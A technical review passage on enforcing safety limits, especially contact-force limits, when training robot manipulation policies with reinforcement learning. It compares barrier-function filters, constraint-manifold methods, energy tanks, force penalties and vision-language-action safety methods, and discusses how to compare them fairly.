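A safety layer checks each action the policy proposes against a model of which actions are safe in the current state. It replaces any action that would break a limit with the closest safe one, a step called action projection, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model is right and a safe action always exists, the robot never executes an unsafe one, even during training.

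Suppose the model allows the peg to descend at up to 50 mm/s near the rim. Proposals of 60 and 600 mm/s are then both projected to 50 mm/s and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer the policy towards the slower one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. Building the projection into the policy as its last layer doesn't remove the problem, because the gradient then loses the component that would move an unsafe proposal back towards the safe set.

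### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) restricts how fast a robot may approach a limit. The designer writes a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter then allows a velocity v only if

∇h · v ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the remaining margin may shrink. If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 10 cm away, but only up to 0.05 m/s when it is 1 cm away.

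Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula that corrects an unsafe velocity in one step:

v_safe = v + ∇h · (−αh − ∇h · v)/‖∇h‖²

This adds just enough motion away from the limit to satisfy the condition, and it needs little enough computation to run in 4,096 simulated environments at once. With several limits, the program generally has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

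In continuous time, a robot that starts in a safe state and obeys the condition stays safe. A computer issues commands only at intervals, so Yang and colleagues prove a weaker result, that h can fall below zero only by an amount that approaches zero as the time step shrinks. They consider a time step of at most 0.01 seconds short enough in practice.

Their proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Real controllers lag behind, so *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tightens each barrier to allow for the tracking error. Its barriers keep the robot inside its workspace and the actuators within their travel limits, but they do not limit contact force.

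A filter's limits may also conflict, so that no command satisfies all of them. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a slack variable, which permits a violation at a large penalty. The controller can then always produce a command, but whenever the limits conflict, they become a weighted trade-off again. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) guarantees limits on joint position and speed for a simulated arm but treats its torque limits as soft.

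### Force limits during an impact

A barrier on distance would keep the peg from touching the rim. A designer can instead allow contact but limit the peg's approach speed, for example to 0.05 + 5d metres per second, where d is the estimated distance to the rim in metres.

Suppose the gripper and peg have a mass of 0.5 kg and the rim behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. If we ignore the push from the arm, the force peaks 3.5 milliseconds after contact, at about 11 N for an impact at 0.05 m/s and 45 N at 0.2 m/s. A filter that runs 50 times a second will usually miss the peak, and one that runs 1,000 times a second runs only three or four times before it.

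Limiting the approach speed avoids this problem but depends on knowing where the rim is. If the rim is 10 mm closer than estimated, the formula allows contact at 0.1 m/s and the force reaches 22 N. To guarantee a 20 N limit, the designer needs reliable bounds on the position error, the moving mass and the stiffness of the contact.

*Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) defines the barrier h as the force limit minus the contact force. The simulator smooths contact by setting force × gap equal to a small constant, κ. With κ = 0.0001 in SI units, the modelled force is already 0.25 N at a gap of 0.4 mm. Because the force changes smoothly, the program can calculate how a small change in the command would affect the force.

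At each step, the program simulates the proposed command, approximates the next force as a linear function of the command, and selects the command closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition. In a test with a simulated box and a limit of 0.25 N, this standard filter kept the force within the limit at only one of four values of κ, and both larger and smaller values led to violations.

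Reducing κ made the force prediction more accurate but also changed how close the box came to the surface. The filter steered the predicted force up to the limit, so even a small underestimate could cause a violation. Lee and colleagues therefore simulate short runs near the limit, use them to choose κ, and subtract a fixed safety margin from the predicted h. This removed the violations in simulations of four systems. However, the margin's reliability depends on the range of contacts in those runs, and extending the guarantee to unsmoothed contact requires a bound on the smoothing error.

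The difficulty extends beyond one simulator. Zhang and colleagues note that a single barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins or changes from sticking to sliding. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, likewise describes the guarantees of force-limiting filters as conditional, because contact is hard to model. Soft robots are probably an easier case, because their contact force builds up more gradually. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses barriers to limit the force of a soft arm.

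### Choosing only among safe motions

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", lets the policy choose only among motions that respect the limits, so there is no unsafe proposal to correct. For a limit k(s) ≤ 0 on the state s, it adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 such that

k(s) + μ = 0

The slack measures how much room is left. The pairs of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the policy's output sets a direction and speed along it. If the limit is a wall, for example, the same output might move the gripper towards it at 0.5 m/s with 10 cm of slack and at 0.05 m/s with 1 cm.

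*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes the calculation at each step. The program uses the derivatives of the constraint equations to find the directions in which the equations stay satisfied, then combines those directions according to the policy's output. It also adds a correction towards the surface where the equations hold, because movement in finite steps drifts off it.

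*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) proves that this keeps the robot safe if its dynamics are known, the command enters them linearly and the constraints have continuous derivatives. Bounded disturbances can still cause violations, but the violations are bounded too. The team used the method to continue training an air hockey policy on a real robot. They call air hockey contact-rich, although its contacts are momentary.

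A contact-force limit doesn't fit the assumption about derivatives. In a simple spring model, the force is zero until the peg touches the rim and then rises in proportion to the compression, so its slope jumps at contact. Liu and colleagues suggest approximating awkward constraints with smooth functions such as neural networks. But the experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that the amount of smoothing can determine whether a robot stays within a force limit.

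According to *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning the constraint during training causes the same policy output to produce different robot commands at different times, which can make training fail.

### Compliance and energy limits

A compliant controller limits how much force a bad command can produce. With the 2,000 N/m controller from the earlier example, the program can limit the steady push to 20 N by keeping the target within 10 mm of the gripper's measured position, whatever the policy outputs. At each step, the program subtracts the measured position from the target and clips the difference, which requires neither a force sensor nor a model of the rim. The limit holds only if the controller delivers the intended stiffness, and it does not apply to the force of an impact, which comes from the gripper's momentum.

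Low stiffness also makes delayed sensing less dangerous. If a touch signal arrives 20 ms late while the target advances at 0.05 m/s, the target moves another millimetre into the surface. This adds 2 N of force at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m but 20 N at 20,000 N/m. But a softer arm holds its position less accurately and may not push hard enough to overcome friction in a tight hole.

An energy tank limits the energy that the robot can put into a contact. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, calculate the power p as the size of the commanded force times velocity, including torque and rotation. They then multiply the command by

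γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

where P_max is the power limit, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the time step. Here γ is a scaling factor, not the discount factor. After each step, the program subtracts γ·p·Δt from the tank.

A push of 20 N at 0.2 m/s would use 4 watts, so with a power limit of 1 watt, the program reduces the force to 5 N. But a push of 100 N against a rigid wall uses no power because nothing moves, so the program leaves it unchanged as long as the tank isn't empty. The formula therefore doesn't limit static forces, although Huang and colleagues write that the tank keeps interaction forces within safe limits. The tank also never refills, even when the environment pushes energy back into the robot, so a long task could empty it.

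*Compliant Explicit Reference Governor for Contact Friendly Robotic Manipulators* (2025) leaves the existing controller unchanged and adjusts the target it receives. The robot must either avoid contact or keep its mechanical energy below a bound during contact. The resulting force still depends on the stiffness of the surface. A 0.002-joule impact peaks at 20 N on the rim described above and at 63 N on one ten times as stiff. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining energy-based control with explicit force limits.

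### Training with and without the filter

A designer can add a filter after training, train the policy with the filter from the start, or train with it and also reward the policy for proposing actions that need no correction. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, a policy trained without the filter may never learn to act safely by itself, while one trained with it may come to rely on it.

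Adding a CBF filter to a stable controller can also make the system cycle endlessly, diverge or settle in the wrong place, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For example, a peg might come to rest on the rim of the hole if the policy keeps pushing down while the filter keeps stopping it. Chen and colleagues optimise the controller and filter together, which removed some of these unwanted resting points in obstacle-avoidance simulations, but their method covers only linear systems.

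Training with the filter does not have to reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment. They prove that the best policy in this filtered environment, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limit. This result requires a filter that blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation and no others.

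In one set of tests, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting walls or pillars, or follow a circle without hitting walls. One filter used simulation to check that the car could still come to a safe stop before allowing each action. With this filter, there were no violations during training in five runs per task, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. A faster filter based on a learned safety estimate allowed some violations.

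This result is harder to apply to contact tasks, because an arm that stops while pressing on something may keep pressing, whereas a stopped car is safe. A perfect filter also blocks any action that could have an unsafe outcome, so if every touch carries some risk, it rules out insertion, just as a very large penalty does.

The policy may also need the filter for good. Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a point robot around obstacles, and tested each in 1,000 random environments:

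| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed at runtime, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no safety measures. The safety reward largely fixed this. It penalises a proposed action according to how far it breaks the barrier condition and how much the filter has to change it, so a proposal of 600 mm/s gets a larger penalty than one of 60 mm/s. But it also reintroduces a fixed penalty weight, set to 100 in this task. Without the runtime filter, the combined method was barely better than the safety reward alone, although training with random disturbances to the motion widened the gap to 91.7% against 87.6%.

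Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid with both safety measures and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy sensing makes filters hard to use on real robots. It climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the measures could not climb. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the filter on after training, so the policy is still protected even when it has learned to avoid triggering the filter.

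A filter can also hide a poor reward. Suppose the reward has no force term and the filter limits every contact force to 20 N. The policy may command much harder pushes in every attempt, yet the training records will show no violations. The designer may only discover this when a real part is stiffer than the filter's model assumes and the contact force exceeds the limit. Recording how often and by how much the filter changes commands would reveal the problem earlier, as would running the policy in simulation with the filter switched off.

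## What constraints change in arm and hand manipulation

There is less evidence comparing penalties with constraints on robot arms than on walking robots, where researchers have trained the same machine both ways. The best-documented arm experiments compare a reward that includes contact force with one that doesn't, and they enforce the force limit with a penalty rather than a multiplier or a barrier. They show how a force limit affects a manipulation task, but provide much less evidence about which training method enforces it best.

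### Less force and more success

In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran 855 trials on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to push an 8 mm peg into a socket with 0.5 mm of clearance, fit a gear between others so that the teeth meshed, and thread an M16 nut onto a bolt. The policies learned in simulation, and their estimate of the fixed part's position could be off by up to 5 mm.

The reward includes a force penalty:

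−β · max(0, F − F_th)

Here F is the contact force, F_th is a threshold and β is a fixed weight. The policy also receives the threshold as an input, and training varies it between episodes, so an engineer can change the threshold without retraining.

To measure the penalty's effect, the team trained a version without it that still sensed force and trained under the same randomised physics, then ran it at two controller stiffnesses. IndustReal is an earlier method whose policies do not sense force. Each row covers 45 trials, with three training seeds, and gives the mean and highest force in a trial, each averaged across trials.

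| Task | Policy | Success | Mean force | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | With penalty | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg | No penalty, same stiffness | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| Peg | No penalty, softer | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| Peg | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
| Gear | With penalty | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear | No penalty, same stiffness | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| Gear | No penalty, softer | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |
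| Gear | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| Nut | With penalty | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| Nut | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

At the same stiffness, the penalty lowered force and raised the success rate. The 13-point gain on the peg could be due to chance, with 45 trials, but the 25-point gain on the gear almost certainly isn't.

The force limit probably helped by reducing slip. The policies do not observe how the part sits in the gripper, so they cannot easily compensate when a hard contact shifts it. Without the penalty, the nut slipped out of the gripper every time, and the team left that row out of its results. When excessive force also makes the task fail, a force limit and a task reward favour much the same behaviour.

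Success rates alone would not have shown the difference between FORGE and IndustReal on the peg. If each policy's peak forces are normally distributed, about three-quarters of IndustReal's trials exceeded 20 N, compared with well under 1% of FORGE's.

The penalty reduced sustained force more than peak force. On the peg, mean force fell by 48% and peak force by 23%. On the gear, they fell by 16% and 4%. One likely reason is that the penalty sums the excess force over all steps, so one step 5 N above the threshold adds the same penalty as five steps 1 N above it. The policy also acts only 15 times a second, which is too slow to react to a first impact.

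Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that their policy keeps force within its threshold across a wide range of stiffnesses. They base this on a separate test that compared each trial's mean force with a threshold of 7.5 N. If the main trials used the same threshold, the average peak force on the peg was about 70% above it. Their conclusion therefore applies to sustained force, and brief peaks could still break a brittle part.

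Without any penalty, the softer controller had lower peak forces than the penalised policy on both tasks. An engineer who cares mainly about peak force may gain more by reducing stiffness than by changing the reward. But the softer controller succeeded less often, and on the gear its success rate was 16 points lower for a 27% reduction in peak force.

Force sensing mattered most when conditions changed. A policy trained with the penalty and no force readings still inserted the peg in 82% of trials but threaded the nut in only 40%. Its contact force also varied widely between trials and often exceeded the threshold on stiffer controllers. Training with a penalty can make a policy's movements generally gentle, but the policy needs to sense force to adjust them when the controller pushes harder than expected.

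### When a tighter limit costs success

Noseworthy and colleagues tested force limits lower than a task requires, using a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close. The program started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N whenever the policy failed to report success. In ten repetitions, the buckle closed once with the threshold at 12.5 N and nine times with it at 17.5 N. If the buckle really needs 15 N, the policy exceeded its threshold by at least 2.5 N in the early success, which a penalty allows.

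This procedure is useful for finding how much force a part needs. It would be dangerous for a part that breaks at 10 N, because the program would raise the threshold past 10 N without any sign of it. The procedure also depends on the policy detecting success correctly, which it did in 27 of 29 attempts.

The team then set a high enough threshold from the start and varied the buckle's starting position more widely. Only six of ten attempts succeeded, because the part slipped in the gripper. Pushing hard is safe only after the buckle lines up with its socket, so the task needs a low limit first and a higher one later. The satellite-capture policy also needed different limits for different phases, but its limits tightened on contact.

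*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng) studies force limits close to what insertion normally produces. A simulated Franka arm pushes a peg into a bore tilted by 17°, with limits between 6.5 and 9 N. The policy receives the limit as an input and chooses how fast to advance and how stiff the controller should be. With this method (CG-RL), 85.8% of attempts succeeded without exceeding the limit, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points across five training seeds. A baseline with a fixed, mid-range controller gain reached 50.1%.

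Much of this gap depends on where He and Deng set the limits. They first measured the peak forces of controllers with fixed gains, then chose limits that were strict or lenient relative to those peaks. The controllers completed the insertion in all 63 calibration trials, so most of the baseline's later failures were probably force violations. The same baseline would have looked much better with limits a few newtons higher.

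The reward also prescribes part of the behaviour that the policy appears to learn. It sets a target speed that falls as the force approaches the limit and rises when the limit is more generous, and it penalises the policy for departing from that target. The same policy without the limit as an input did not adjust its speed to the limit. This confirms that CG-RL uses the input, but the designers had already specified slowing down in the reward.

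CG-RL guarantees only that the controller gain stays within a permitted range, by projecting it into that range. It discourages excess force with two penalties that begin below the force limit. The limit covers only force along the axis of the bore, although a tilted insertion also produces substantial sideways force. A peg could therefore stay within the limit and still be damaged by sideways force.

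*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* extends FORGE's approach. Its policy adjusts the joint targets beneath a separate task command, and an extra input sets whether it prioritizes the commanded motion or yields to contact. An operator can therefore decide when lower force is worth a less accurate movement.

### When the robot never learns the task

In the earlier button-pressing experiment, a large collision penalty produced policies that never touched the button. FORGE also penalises force, but its policies learned to make contact, probably because its robot had more help finding the goal. FORGE rewards progress towards the target pose, adds bonuses for placing the part and finishing the task, and doesn't penalise contact below the threshold. The threshold also varies, so some training episodes allow clumsier contact than others.

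CG-RL gives the policy even more help. A motion sequence derived from the parts' design files supplies the basic insertion, and the policy can shift it by at most 0.5 mm along each axis and 0.75° about it. The simulator also supplies the hole's exact position. Neither study shows that a force penalty would work if the robot had to discover insertion by chance, and FORGE's training became unstable when the standard deviation of the position error exceeded 2.5 mm.

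*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (Toussaint, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much starting positions matter. In one of its simulated tasks, a Panda arm has to move a ball to any feasible target, using any part of the arm. The method uses constraints to generate the states in which episodes begin, rather than to limit what the policy does. A solver looks for arrangements in which objects touch without overlapping, contact forces stay within friction limits, and the ball can stay at rest.

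| Starting states | Mean success over five runs |
|---|---|
| Random drops | 0.5% |
| Generated by the solver | 52.7% |
| Also states between start and goal | 63.0% |
| Also starting near the goal at first | 92.9% |

The solver generated the goals for all four versions, which used the same basic learning algorithm. A designer could make a force limit easier to learn by starting some episodes with the peg resting lightly in the hole. The policy could then practise gentle insertion before penalties for clumsy contact led it to avoid the hole.

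### Rewarding how contact is made

A reward based on an object's position does not depend on which surfaces touched as the object moved. A block that slides cleanly into a hole can earn the same reward as one that scrapes over a rim that the simulator models badly. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConCent* that such a reward gives too little guidance for contact-rich tasks, because different contacts can produce the same object motion, and only some of them work on a real robot.

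Their method starts from one recorded demonstration. An optimiser adjusts the shapes of the simulated objects until replaying the robot's actions reproduces the motion of the real object. The program then records which surfaces touch at each stage. For a block and a shape-sorting box, the stages are gripping the block, bringing it to the edge of the hole, and touching the hole's inner wall. During training, the main reward is

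exp(−d_max/σ)

where d_max is the largest distance between any pair of surfaces that should be touching, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Using the largest distance prevents the policy from earning a high reward by closing only the easy pairs.

Kim, Saito and colleagues describe the contact sequence as a set of physical constraints, but it enters training as a reward term, so other terms can outweigh it. No term measures force, so a violent insertion can receive the same contact reward as a gentle one.

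The test of the method on a real arm used a 40 mm block and a 42 mm hole, which leaves 1 mm on each side of a centred block. The alternative reward scored horizontal alignment, depth and success. All four versions used the same policy for picking up and aligning the block and started from the same 20 arrangements.

| Simulated shapes | Contact-sequence reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
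| Adjusted to the demonstration | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Not adjusted | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The contact reward helped only when the simulated shapes had been adjusted. With the original shapes, it did slightly worse than the hand-written reward, presumably because it taught the policy to reproduce contacts in the wrong places. Even with adjusted shapes, a difference as large as 16 against 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two rewards were equally good, and the evidence for the contact reward is weaker than the evidence for adjusting the shapes.

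The method also introduces a possible exploit. To save computation, it simulates physical collisions for only 78 of the 512 spheres that make up the objects. The rest can pass through other surfaces, but the policy loses reward when they do, and the episode ends if the overlap is severe. Because this overlap is penalized rather than physically prevented, a policy might accept some of it to make faster progress.

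Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, used a real robot with touch sensors in its fingertips to compare contact rewards for peeling cucumbers. They started with a policy trained on expert demonstrations and updated it from recorded attempts. Their own reward measures how closely a predicted movement and its contact pattern match those of experts. A further step, called failure correction below, moves poor predictions from failed attempts towards similar expert examples. They tested each version in 20 trials.

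| Update | Success | Force error |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 75% | 2.04 |
| Grasp-intensity reward | 70% | 1.78 |
| Reward in the style of HapticVLA | 70% | 1.69 |
| Expert-match reward, no failure correction | 80% | 2.89 |
| Expert-match reward with failure correction | 85% | 0.51 |

The force error is the average difference from an expert's force profile, with force estimated from how much the touch sensor deforms. Without failure correction, the expert-match reward raised success slightly but increased the force error, possibly because this version learns only from successful attempts and gives all of them some weight, including rough ones. Correction made the large difference in force error, while success differed by at most three trials in 20.

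Lower force error did not always come with a higher success rate. In plate wiping, an existing update method called RECAP reduced the error from 3.44 to 1.92, but success fell from 100% to 80%. The error also does not distinguish pressing too softly from pressing too hard, so a policy could have a low average error and still briefly exceed a force limit. The experiment is good evidence about imitating an expert's touch, but it does not test a hard constraint.

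### Pretrained policies that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SafeVLA treats the fine-tuning of such a model as a constrained Markov decision process, with a separate limit for each kind of safety cost. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the method also includes defining tests for unsafe behaviour, provoking that behaviour, turning it into costs and evaluating the model in several scenarios. Provoking unsafe behaviour is important because a competent model may otherwise violate a limit too rarely to learn from the violations.

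Fine-tuning should reduce the exploration problem, since a pretrained model may already be able to reach and touch the right object, so a penalty is less likely to teach it to avoid the task altogether. But the model still has to learn how much force is acceptable, and images contain little information about that. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow progress on VLA safety in contact tasks partly to a shortage of good data on failures and near misses.

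*VLSA* (2025) criticizes methods such as SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective and not enforcing limits while the robot is running. The first criticism is only partly fair, because SafeVLA trains with explicit constraints. But those constraints apply to expected totals, and the finished model acts without checking them. *VLSA* instead adds a safety layer at runtime, without further training. For contact force, such a layer would have the same modelling problems as any other filter.

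*ShieldVLA* (2026) defines a safety margin ℓ, which is negative during a violation, and its safety critic estimates the minimum margin instead of a sum of violations. For the peg, ℓ could be 20 N minus the contact force. An ordinary cost critic adds up the violations, so 40 steps at 21 N and one step at 60 N both give a total of 40. Ignoring discounting, the minimum margins in these two cases are −1 N and −40 N, so the *ShieldVLA* critic can distinguish a slight, lasting excess from a dangerous impact, which makes it a better match for a limit on peak force.

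Even with a good critic, researchers must still decide how to use its estimates in training. *ShieldVLA* identifies this as a second difficulty and aims to avoid the coupled updates of Lagrangian methods, which caused the oscillations in the earlier peg example.

*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the danger of practising on a real robot. It fine-tunes a VLA on imagined attempts generated by a world model, a learned network that predicts how a scene will develop. Both task rewards and safety costs come from these attempts. Enforcing a 20 N limit this way would require the world model to predict contact force accurately. Otherwise, a policy could exploit the model's errors, just as it can exploit a simulator's.

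### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test changes only the feature under study. The real-robot experiments by Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. A Franka arm slid a plastic cylinder through a maze about 1 m long, guided by touch and without a camera. Both policies had the energy tank described earlier, but one planned whole trajectories and the other chose a velocity at every step:

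| Measure | Whole trajectories | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| "Peak" force | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time limit (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The tank was active in both cases, so these results concern the form of the actions. Huang and colleagues compared policies with and without the tank in box pushing. In simulation, they report that the tank limited bursts of power during training and that policies without it were less stable. They report the same ranking of methods on the real robot, but they describe the two step-by-step policies there, one with the tank and one without, as a group, so their account does not isolate the tank's effect on hardware. In the maze task, they gave the step-by-step policy extra reward terms for slip and heading because it did not perform consistently without them. They don't say how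 much they tuned this weaker method.

The force figures in the maze test are 95th percentiles. If an attempt lasts 20 seconds and the robot records force 100 times a second, 100 readings, or a full second of contact, can exceed the reported "peak". The robot also spent time above the power limit, which the tank was supposed to prevent, probably because the tank scales the commanded force while the metric uses the measured force. A study of a hard limit should report the highest force in each attempt and the share of attempts that exceed the limit.

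Results from a small number of trials are very uncertain. If a robot breaks nothing in 20 attempts, its true breakage rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% with reasonable reliability takes about 290 trials per policy. Most hardware studies can't run that many, so they can detect large effects, such as the one from adjusting the shapes in ConCent, but not differences of a few trials.

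More trials of the same policy don't replace more training runs. In the ball-moving task, the version with 63% average success had a standard deviation of 41.5 points across five runs, so a single run could have made the method look very good or very poor. The learning algorithm mattered as much. With the most helpful starting states, Toussaint and colleagues obtained 92.9% success with their default algorithm and 6.6% with an implementation of TD3, an older algorithm. They gave both algorithms the same settings, which may not have suited TD3.

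The baseline also needs as much tuning as the constrained method. FORGE tested its policy without a penalty at two stiffnesses, and the softer setting had the lowest peak forces. If it had tested only the stiffer setting, the penalty would have looked like the best way to reduce peak forces. Neither FORGE nor CG-RL compares its fixed penalty weights with a method that adjusts them during training, so their results can't show whether such a method would do better.

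To compare fixed penalties and constraints directly on the peg task, experimenters would train one group of policies with a range of penalty weights and another with a range of constraint levels, using the same sensors, controller, learning algorithm and number of training runs. They would then compare success and speed between policies that exceed 20 N in the same share of attempts. Otherwise, a method could appear more successful only because it presses harder, or safer only because it avoids contact.
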